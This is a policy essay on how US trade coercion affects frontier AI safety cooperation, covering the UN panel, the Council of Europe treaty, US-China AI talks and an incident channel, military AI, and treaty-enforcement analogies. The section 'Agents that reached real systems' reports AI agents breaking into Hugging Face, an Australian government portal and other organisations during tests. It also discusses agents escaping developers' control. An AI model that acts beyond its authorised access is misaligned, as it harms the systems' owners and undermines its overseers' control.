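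The British suspension is firmer evidence for the opposite view, that bundling lets governments use safety work as leverage in trade disputes. Washington withheld an agreement on AI testing to win concessions on unrelated subjects. The damage was limited because the testers had worked together before the deal and could continue without it. More ambitious cooperation would be easier to stop. Officials could not carry on informally after a suspension if ministers had to approve every exchange of secret test results, or if inspectors depended on an agreement for their access.

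In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the country would also work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. She presented this as a way to shape a technology that the United States and China dominate, and did not link it to the suspended deal. Many of these countries wanted to learn from UK AISI's tests of Mythos, so Britain has something to offer them whatever happens in its trade talks with Washington. Mythos is an American model, however, so they would still need consent from its developer and from Washington to test its successors themselves.

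## US positions at the United Nations and in talks with China

Since September 2025 the Trump administration has opposed giving international bodies a role in governing AI. In 2026 it also agreed with China, its main rival in AI, to discuss the technology's risks and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Allies could see both policies on 19 November 2026, when Trump condemned global regulation in a speech in Shenzhen and met Xi Jinping there.

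### The UN panel and dialogue

The United States used to lead on AI at the United Nations. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China co-sponsored the resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies, again without a vote. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who write an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments and other interested parties. Its first session is set for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can regulate companies or bind governments. Member states asked the panel not to prescribe policy and kept military AI out of both bodies' work.

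A month later, on 24 September 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House science office told the Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump had been less hostile the day before, when he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the treaty banning biological weapons, using an AI system for verification. He said he hoped the UN would help, but didn't explain how the system would work.

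The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. US diplomats argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

That is an odd complaint about a group of scientists who summarise research. The administration may have been thinking of the UN's climate panel, which Trump had ordered the United States to leave a month earlier. Governments cite that panel's reports when they negotiate emissions targets. Governments that agree on a scientific account of a risk find it easier to argue for common rules, so an administration that doesn't want the rules has a reason to oppose such a panel.

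The vote also makes it more likely that the passages on the UN were a serious obstacle to the United States signing in Paris. About a week after voting against the panel, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which did not mention the UN.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. On 5 September 2024 it opened a binding treaty for signature, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Biden administration signed the treaty that day, alongside Britain and the EU, but left office without ratifying it. A signature alone does not oblige the United States to carry out the convention. Ratification under Trump seems very unlikely, given what he and Kratsios have said about global rules.

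Some of the convention's duties resemble those of a frontier safety agreement. Each party must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems. The measures must include testing before first use "where appropriate", and each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or a moratorium.

But these duties concern risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A catastrophe would violate the right to life, so a government could use the convention to justify a frontier safety law, though it would not have to pass one. Parties don't have to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons or escapes its operators' control. They also don't have to let foreign inspectors in or limit training.

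The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These exemptions matter because many of the severe risks that governments discussed at Bletchley involve security, and several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still training or testing their models.

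The convention also gives governments a lot of discretion over how it applies to companies. They must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, they can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". They report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot impose fines. The convention shows that dozens of governments can agree on a binding AI treaty, but they agreed partly because it leaves out most of what would make a frontier agreement difficult.

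### Trump in Shenzhen and the G20

Trump restated the American position at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026): "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI, or "super intelligence", is his term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* carries a wire report of the same remarks.

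After the summit, Trump described his talks with Xi quite differently. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times report, quotes him telling a Fox News correspondent that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference, he also spoke of "joint guardrails".

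Trump often speaks loosely, so I would not treat each phrase as policy. But the two positions are compatible if his main objection is to who makes the rules. At the UN, the United States can lose a vote by 117 to 2. In a bilateral deal, it has to persuade only one other government, and no international body can later interpret the deal against it.

The administration has taken the same line in the G20, which the US chairs this year. On 1 September a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The next day, G20 technology ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted a consensus statement on AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). Its principles aim to speed up innovation,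 investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). China and the EU are both members, so Washington joined them for a second time in 2026 in a broad statement that favoured innovation.

The G20 leaders' summit had not taken place by early December. It is scheduled for 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Miami, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026). The United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and made AI and other new technologies one of three main subjects, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*.

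The known dispute over the summit declaration is about trade. According to a Russian regional news report, *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Осколкова, 2026), the United States wants to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and other members object. Negotiators planned a final round on 11 and 12 December. The tariff dispute could prevent the G20 from adopting any declaration, even if members agree on the AI passages.

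*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who saw the summit mainly as a setting for another meeting between Trump and Xi. That was in July, before the Trump administration had held any AI dialogue with China.

### Agents that reached real systems

Between the UN vote in February and the Shenzhen summit, AI agents repeatedly accessed real computer systems that their developers had not meant them to access. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, says OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal.

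These incidents gave governments a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government, its investigators would have traced the intrusion to an American company. The US government would have said that nobody ordered it, but it would also say that about a deliberate attack. To be believed, it might have had to share the agents' instructions and activity records, which the company might consider trade secrets. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom AFP quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised the same possibility and thought a hotline could be a step in the right direction.

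The heads of some AI labs also began asking for a slower pace. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than people. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", which is a weaker demand than a slowdown.

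Trump did not accept the case for slowing down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold the talks, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so the incidents can't explain why the talks began. By May, governments knew that new models were becoming good at hacking, because Britain's testers had reported in April that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. The incidents more plausibly explain why the two sides chose a warning channel as one of their first projects.

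### Three summits in 2026

The United States and China had held only one official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 under Biden, before a new one began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

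Trade negotiators run the AI dialogue on both sides. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noticed this soon after the May summit and contrasted it with the earlier dialogue, which diplomats and science officials had handled. They thought the trade teams offered a stable channel because they met often, but expected the AI talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. In September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the new dialogue's first session took place within the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired it.

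Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government afterwards published its own list of results. The seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) is a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", together with a channel for AI incidents. The American list, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes both in nearly the same words but with "SI" instead of "AI". The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", a point missing from the Chinese list.

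The two governments' agreement on wording is a good sign, but they promised only to exchange views and establish a channel, with no date for it to open. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs but analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. United Daily News reported that the next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. It is not clear what, if anything, the session produced.

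The main points stand as follows.

| Subject | Published text | Officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Bessent: it should prevent misunderstandings |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments agreed in September to establish one | Bessent: for direct alerts about serious incidents |
| Ways of testing models before release | None | Bessent expected an exchange |
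| Human control | Beijing's November account: AI should stay under human control | Bessent: humans involved in major military actions |
| "Joint guardrails" and moderate regulation | None | Trump, after Shenzhen |

None of this appears to legally bind either country. The September texts are separate public summaries rather than a signed agreement, and they do not require either country to send a particular warning or share a particular test. Either government could stop taking part without breaking a treaty. The remarks about testing and regulation commit China to even less, because only American officials made them.

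### The incident channel

Two governments that want to warn each other about AI incidents need to define an incident, name the officials who will answer at any hour, and agree how quickly to send a warning and what it must contain. They also need to decide whether the government that receives a warning can ask questions or see evidence.

In September the two sides did not specify which incidents would be serious enough to report or what they would tell each other, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In mid-November an investor, Stephen Wu, gave AFP examples of what the text might or might not cover: a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, and a market crash. After the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported an agreement in principle to "explore"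 a way of notifying each other, and said its scope and operation remained unclear. That sounds no firmer than the governments' published September agreement to "establish" a channel.

The channel's usefulness would depend on the definition of an incident. If the definition covers only attacks on the other country's infrastructure, a government would not have to report an agent that escaped its developer's control but did no damage abroad. Such a near miss may be the most useful thing to share, because the other country's developers could be about to make the same mistake. It is also the most embarrassing thing to share, and doing so may reveal what a company's newest model can do.

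The Cold War hotline is a partial precedent for a channel to report AI incidents. Washington and Moscow set up their direct link in 1963, and in 1971 they signed a binding agreement to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that risked detonating a nuclear weapon. That agreement took effect on signature, without a Senate vote, so a president who wanted a binding duty to warn about AI incidents could agree to one the same way. But a government usually knows when it has lost control of a nuclear weapon, whereas a company may take days to discover what its AI agents have done. An AI channel would therefore depend on a reporting duty for companies, like the one the Super Intelligence Force was to examine.

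A channel also fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials who set up a new AI channel would need to use it regularly for small matters, so that both sides get used to answering.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent announced the military understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the leaders met. In a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that no "major" military operation should start without a person involved. These are different standards, because many military decisions are minor.

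VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The closest Chinese wording is from Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention the armed forces.

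The leaders could have put it in writing, since on the same day Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued identical copies of a declaration that said a nuclear war must never be fought and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Blaze's *Here's what Trump, Xi, and Putin agreed to in China* (2026) reports four points, including ones on international institutions, energy and nuclear weapons, but none on AI. There may have been no time to negotiate a text on military AI, or one side may not have wanted to commit to specific wording.

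Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that agreement in its written account of the meeting. The new understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but the source for it is a television interview.

It also leaves "involved" undefined, so an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after ten seconds would count as involved, which few people would find reassuring. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, who agreed with the principle, told VOA that commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on machines unless governments defined which decisions must stay with humans. Neither country could easily check the other's behaviour, because the relevant software and procedures are secret. Meanwhile, both are automating their armed forces.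 Frudd reports that Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September.

The understanding is somewhat useful as a starting point for negotiators, but it has little to do with testing frontier models and would not stop a company from building a dangerous one.

### Tariff cuts and chip controls

The AI talks were part of a larger negotiation. In September the two governments agreed to recommend lower tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction, including American farm products and Chinese toys and small appliances. China also promised to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reproduces most of the White House's list. The two sides extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027.

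The United States did not relax its controls on advanced chips in return. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in foreign data centres that use advanced American chips. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence.

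He reconciled cooperation with competition by arguing that Chinese models were dangerous and behind AI-based cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. If both governments believe that safety depends on leading, neither will want a limit on how fast its own companies develop AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

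Running the talks through trade officials also risks letting trade disputes disrupt them. In December 2025 Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain over beef, taxes and online content. If the truce with China lapses in January, or Beijing retaliates over chips, the officials responsible for continuing the AI dialogue would also be fighting over tariffs. They did continue it in November despite the new chip controls, which is mildly encouraging.

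### What allies can infer

Six days after Trump met Xi, USTR proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. A Chinese spokesman called claims about excess capacity a "false premise", UA.News' *China and US hold first agricultural trade talks* reports. Allied governments could conclude, with some reason, that Washington is offering its rival a channel for AI safety talks while proposing tariffs on its friends. But talking to Washington about AI did not spare China from the tariff proposals, and it would probably not spare an ally.

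The evidence better supports the inference that Washington does not offer safety channels in exchange for concessions on digital rules. Xinhua's list of eight results includes no Chinese concession on digital taxes, platform laws or data. Canada dropped its digital tax and South Korea made promises about its platform rules, but neither has announced a comparable channel with Washington.

Allies may also infer that the United States discusses severe risks most readily with a government that could hurt it. China has frontier developers and a large military, and it could mistake an American accident for an attack. Japan is unlikely to make that mistake, so a hotline to Tokyo is less urgent. Setting priorities this way is reasonable, but it gives allies without frontier developers little influence over how the United States and China manage risks that also affect those allies.

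The United States already cooperates more on testing with its allies than with China. The allies have joint exercises and guidance through the Network, and Britain still runs tests with CAISI. Bessent expected Washington and Beijing to exchange testing methods, but they had not yet done so.

The Network has no channel for warning members about incidents, and the San Francisco Declaration did not create one. The EU is partly covered because developers must report serious incidents to its AI Office. Other close allies can rely on their intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, which exchange warnings about ordinary hacking and could do the same for AI agents. Those exchanges may work well, but outsiders can't tell whether they cover a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems.

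Australia belongs to the Network and signed the San Francisco Declaration, but neither arrangement obliged the US government to warn Australia when an American company's agents got into one of its government portals. Trump and Xi have at least promised each other a channel for such cases. The US government could promise its allies the same without creating a global body or changing any digital rules.

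## How trade coercion could change the odds of a binding agreement

Between February 2025 and November 2026, American economic pressure and frontier safety cooperation met or ran side by side in seven cases.

| Case | Pressure, and what it was about | Safety cooperation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit | A warning from Vance, then a memorandum threatening tariffs, over digital taxes and platform rules | The US refused a weak declaration in Paris and endorsed a weaker one in New Delhi |
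| US AI testing institute | No tariff, but an instruction to guard against burdensome foreign regulation | It kept testing models, lost "safety" from its name and later published less |
| International network of institutes | Tariffs on several members over trade in general | All ten members stayed, but they have announced no new joint test since July 2025 |
| EU code of practice | A diplomatic letter against the code; tariff threats and visa bans over other digital rules | The EU kept the main duties on frontier models, and most leading US developers signed |
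| Canada, South Korea and Malaysia | Tariff threats and trade deals, over digital taxes and platform rules | Canada and South Korea carried on; Malaysia signed clauses, never in force, that could hinder inspections |
| Technology Prosperity Deals and Pax Silica | Suspension of the British deal, over food, a digital tax and online safety rules | The British and American institutes still published joint tests |
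| The UN and China | Tariffs and chip controls on China; none at the UN | Washington voted against a UN panel but agreed to a non-binding dialogue and incident channel with Beijing |

Washington objected directly to a frontier safety rule only in the European case, and it withheld safety cooperation to win trade concessions only in the British case. Neither episode ended the cooperation. But no government was negotiating a binding agreement on frontier AI in any of these cases, so none could be an example of coercion preventing one. They are evidence only about how coercion might make such an agreement less likely.

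### Whether allies trust American promises

Governments that join a binding agreement give something up now in return for what others will do later. An ally might hold back a profitable model, or open a laboratory to inspectors, because the United States had promised to do the same. If the United States then withdrew, the ally would have made that concession for nothing. European governments have reason to doubt US promises. Trump threatened in June 2026 to override trade deals a day after the EU had approved its own, and in November USTR kept higher tariffs in reserve for allies that had already signed deals.

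The best-known research on coercion between allies helps explain why Washington pressures them and what it may lose by doing so. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that a threatened government weighs how much it would lose if trade broke down, compared with the government making the threat, and how many more disputes it expects between them. A government that expects many disputes fears that giving way now will weaken it in the next one, so it will bear heavy losses before it concedes.

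| | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose much more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only a little more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner opens with a case in which the most severe sanctions in modern history failed and one in which milder pressure from an ally succeeded. UN sanctions after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, yet it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 the United States refused Israel $10 billion in loan guarantees unless it froze new settlement building. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir would not agree and lost the 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the terms.

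Two hand-picked cases prove little, but Drezner also tested the argument statistically. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) sets it out as a game-theory model and finds strong support for its predictions. In the book, he answers scholars who think that sanctions almost never work. In a database of 116 cases compiled by three economists, more than 35 percent succeeded on the strictest definition and fewer than 30 percent failed completely. The political scientist Robert Pape argues that many of those cases are miscoded.

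Canada's withdrawal of its digital tax two days after Trump broke off trade talks fits Drezner's pattern for allies. But Drezner measured concessions and did not examine whether governments that gave way later joined the coercing country in a treaty on another subject. His model does suggest that if tariff threats arrive every few months, allies will begin to expect frequent conflict, and should then concede less and guard their bargaining position more closely, as adversaries do. Such an ally would hesitate to show American officials the weaknesses of its own AI models or infrastructure.

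A good reply is that these allies have faced US trade coercion before and still cooperated on AI safety. Hopewell's *Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* (2022) describes American pressure during Trump's first term that included tariffs on $45 billion of imported steel and aluminium, which hit the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and a threat to leave the North American Free Trade Agreement. Biden kept many of the tariffs, yet the same allies joined the United States at Bletchley in 2023 and in the network of institutes a year later. The network also lost no members in 2025 and 2026, during a much larger round of tariffs.

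The allies risked little at Bletchley or in the network, however, and governments that still attend meetings on test methods may refuse to let American inspectors see a model's weights. Inspections would reduce the need for trust by showing whether the United States was keeping its promises, but they could not stop a president from leaving the agreement.

### Safety rules that governments never propose

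Fear of retaliation could also stop governments from writing the domestic laws that an agreement would need, and this would be hard to detect. Drezner (2003) points out in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin, so most successful coercion should succeed at the threat stage. A minister who quietly drops a safety bill after reading about tariffs on other countries would leave even less trace, because the minister may never have been threatened.

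The nearest known example is Britain's AI bill, which the government reportedly delayed to align with the United States, though this claim about ministers' motives is hard to confirm. In contrast, South Korea let its AI law take effect two months after making promises to Washington about its platform rules. The EU also kept its requirements for frontier models despite an American request to pause the AI Act.

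Trade coercion seems to work better on smaller countries. CSIS argues that Washington can extract digital concessions when a partner depends heavily on American tariff relief and has little digital trade of its own, and that this works less well on Brazil, South Korea and the EU. If that is right, the governments most likely to give up safety laws are mostly those without frontier developers. Their absence would weaken an agreement less than the absence of the EU or South Korea would.

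These examples are reassuring largely because Washington has rarely threatened anyone over a safety rule. The first large fine on an American developer under the AI Act would be a better test. Fear of retaliation would matter less for a treaty the United States had signed, because Washington could hardly punish an ally for passing a law the treaty required. The fear mainly lowers the odds of an agreement without the United States, and it may slow the domestic laws that would make a later treaty with the United States easier to carry out.

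### Trade clauses and the freedom to sign

A trade clause like the one in Malaysia's agreement could hinder a pact that required inspectors to examine model weights. If dozens of countries accepted the same clause, governments that wanted to inspect American models would have fewer possible partners.

The clauses are not known to restrict anyone yet. CSIS points out that the six signatories' digital markets are tiny compared with those of Brazil, South Korea or the EU. Switzerland, which will host the next AI summit in Geneva, accepted a framework that covers only "harmful digital services taxes" and contains no general ban on discriminatory digital measures.

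The main concern is the precedent that governments can trade away digital regulation. CSIS expects that idea to outlast this administration, though it also asks whether a later one would enforce the clauses. Washington could waive the clauses for a treaty it wanted, so they are mainly another obstacle to allies acting without the United States.

### Bargaining with safety work

Of the seven cases, the suspension of the British technology deal best supports the view that coercion lowers the odds of a binding agreement, because American officials jeopardized cooperation they wanted. A treaty could give them more to withhold. For example, they might delay incident warnings until an ally dropped a digital tax, forcing the ally to choose between its revenue and its safety.

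Yet there is good evidence that linking a security agreement to trade can help governments reach it. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) added data on failed negotiations for military alliances in Europe to a database of concluded alliances, because signed treaties alone could not show whether linkage helps. He used matching to compare negotiations with and without an offer of trade cooperation that were alike in other respects. Between 1860 and 1945, the offers made agreement substantially more likely. His doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

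The effect was not universal. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) found that offers of trade cooperation brought no benefit in talks between 1815 and 1859. Trade provisions may also help an agreement last. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) looked at buffer states, which lie between two hostile neighbours and struggle to keep allies because they are so likely to be invaded. Their allies broke the terms less often when the alliance included trade provisions.

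These findings concern offers, whereas Washington withheld from Britain something it had already promised. The two can be hard to distinguish, because a government that has raised a tariff can then offer to lower it, as USTR has done with Singapore. But a partner that considers the tariff unjustified will probably see relief as the end of a penalty and feel little obligation to make a safety commitment in return. European alliances before 1945 are also only loosely comparable to an agreement on software.

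*Linkage Diplomacy*, a study of the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923, describes two kinds of linkage between economic and security policy. In the first, governments offer economic benefits as a side payment to strengthen security cooperation. In the second, they use close security ties as leverage in economic talks. The study adds that governments avoid side payments that would hurt the ruling party's main supporters. The British technology deal began as the first kind of linkage and became the second within three months.

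In *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid linkage altogether in the talks with China. They want technical experts to exchange testing methods and keep export controls and access to American models out of the discussion. Britain's experience supports this advice for routine work, because the testers' partnership outlasted the political deal. The advice is less useful for a binding agreement that imposes real burdens, because some governments may not sign without a side payment.

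### A common source for both policies

The rival explanation is that the tariffs and the American retreat from safety both came from the Trump administration's objection to foreign authority over American technology companies, whether in taxation, platform regulation or AI inspection. Coercion would then be a result of the attitude that makes a treaty unlikely, and Washington would still refuse to let an international body inspect an American laboratory even if allies repealed every digital tax.

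Vance's Paris speech and the testing institute's new mandate support this, since both combined an objection to foreign regulation with a retreat from AI safety. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* interprets the institutes' new names as a change of purpose, because "safety" suggests a shared vulnerability and "security" suggests a competitive advantage. The names alone are weak evidence of that, since Britain made the same change and kept studying loss of control.

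American policy on frontier risk seems to follow perceived danger much more closely than trade disputes. Canada and South Korea made digital concessions and got no new safety commitment in return. In May 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) noted that the administration had begun to consider a government review of new models after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. The administration then ordered early government access to powerful models and opened talks with China, while continuing to threaten and impose tariffs.

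However, this explanation does not fully account for the suspension of the British deal. Even if both policies have the same source, the tariffs can still do separate harm by making allies less willing to sign.

A binding agreement was already unlikely before the trade coercion began. The governments at Bletchley and Seoul were on good terms and the Biden administration was sympathetic, yet they chose non-binding declarations. Verifying compliance and winning Senate ratification would have been hard under any president. *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, a September 2026 opinion article in The Indian Express, describes a further problem, which is that companies will not slow down while they are competing with each other, and governments will not restrain them while their countries are also competing.

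Whether that race rules out an agreement depends on how large the shared danger is. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a game. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that could ruin both countries.

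In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) reach the more hopeful conclusion that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. Such arguments can reach different conclusions depending on how much they assume racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose one country holds back, and the other would gain G by racing ahead but would raise the probability of a catastrophe by p and lose L if it happened. Racing is worthwhile only if G is greater than p × L. With invented values of 100 for G and 10,000 for L, a government that put the added risk at 0.5 percent would race because the expected loss is 50, while one that put it at 2 percent would hold back because the expected loss is 200.

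A government that would hold back alongside its rival may still race if it expects the rival to cheat, so the optimistic case also needs verification. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audit. The present talks include none of these. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and notes that they have no means of enforcement or verification.

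None of the three quantities in the calculation depends on a tariff on Korean cars or a French digital tax. This supports the view that trade disputes matter less than whether the US and Chinese governments believe the danger is real. But if they did, they would still need other governments to help write, join and enforce the rules.

### Trade penalties inside a treaty

Economic pressure can also hold an agreement together. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a treaty on a shared danger must simultaneously persuade countries to join, make them comply, and require large changes in their behaviour. In his account, the Kyoto Protocol did none of these. The United States stayed out, Canada joined but missed its target by a wide margin, and most members had to do little.

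Barrett's example of successful enforcement is a dispute over American tariffs. In 2002 the United States taxed imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs. The ruling entitled the EU to retaliate, and it threatened tariffs on goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, where George W. Bush had nearly lost the previous election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs in December 2003, shortly before the EU's were due to begin. The threat was credible because the rules permitted retaliation and the EU had an interest in carrying it out.

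The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, tried to keep countries in the agreement by requiring members to limit trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, this removed the competitive advantage of staying out. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) gives two purposes for such rules: to encourage countries to ratify and to stop outsiders from benefiting from sacrifices they have not made.

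The protocol also made joining easier for developing countries by giving them longer deadlines and financial and technical help (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*). Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. Because the protocol combined this help with trade limits, nobody can credit universal ratification to the trade limits alone.

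Lundberg and his co-authors also studied 44 regional trade agreements with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Countries with more exposure to trade agreements, especially agreements with these clauses, ratified later amendments to the protocol faster. The clauses also offset the rise in use of the chemicals that otherwise followed a new trade agreement. They seemed to work whether or not the agreement made them enforceable. An American trade deal could require the partner to join a pact on testing frontier models, whereas the clause Washington negotiated with Malaysia could obstruct inspections.

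Similar penalties for AI might bar countries outside a treaty from buying advanced chips or renting large amounts of computing power. They would resemble the Montreal limits only if the members agreed on them in advance, applied them to every outsider and lifted them for any country that joined. USTR's tariffs meet none of these conditions. A single government sets them, they fall mostly on unrelated goods, and a country can't end them by accepting a safety rule.

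The comparison has other weak points. After the protocol restricted one group of chemicals, industry moved to substitutes, including potent greenhouse gases that the protocol did not cover until 2016. AI developers could likewise respond to a limit on training by finding methods that need less computing power. Scientists can measure banned gases in the atmosphere, which is how they found evidence of new emissions from China, but no comparable measurement would reveal a secret training run.

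Barrett himself warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Recent American policy makes the legitimacy problem worse, because governments that have spent two years resisting tariffs may see a treaty's trade penalty as further coercion. Barrett recommends dividing a large problem into separate but linked agreements, each with the enforcement that suits it. For AI, one agreement could require governments to warn each other about incidents, with no trade penalty for failing to do so, and another could limit training, backed by controls on chips.

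### Chips as a means of enforcement

Advanced chips are the most plausible item for an AI treaty to control. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* compares computing power to uranium in nuclear agreements because both can be traced and measured, and because computing power has a very concentrated supply chain. The analogy is limited because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but they can't tell what a company is doing with its chips by counting them.

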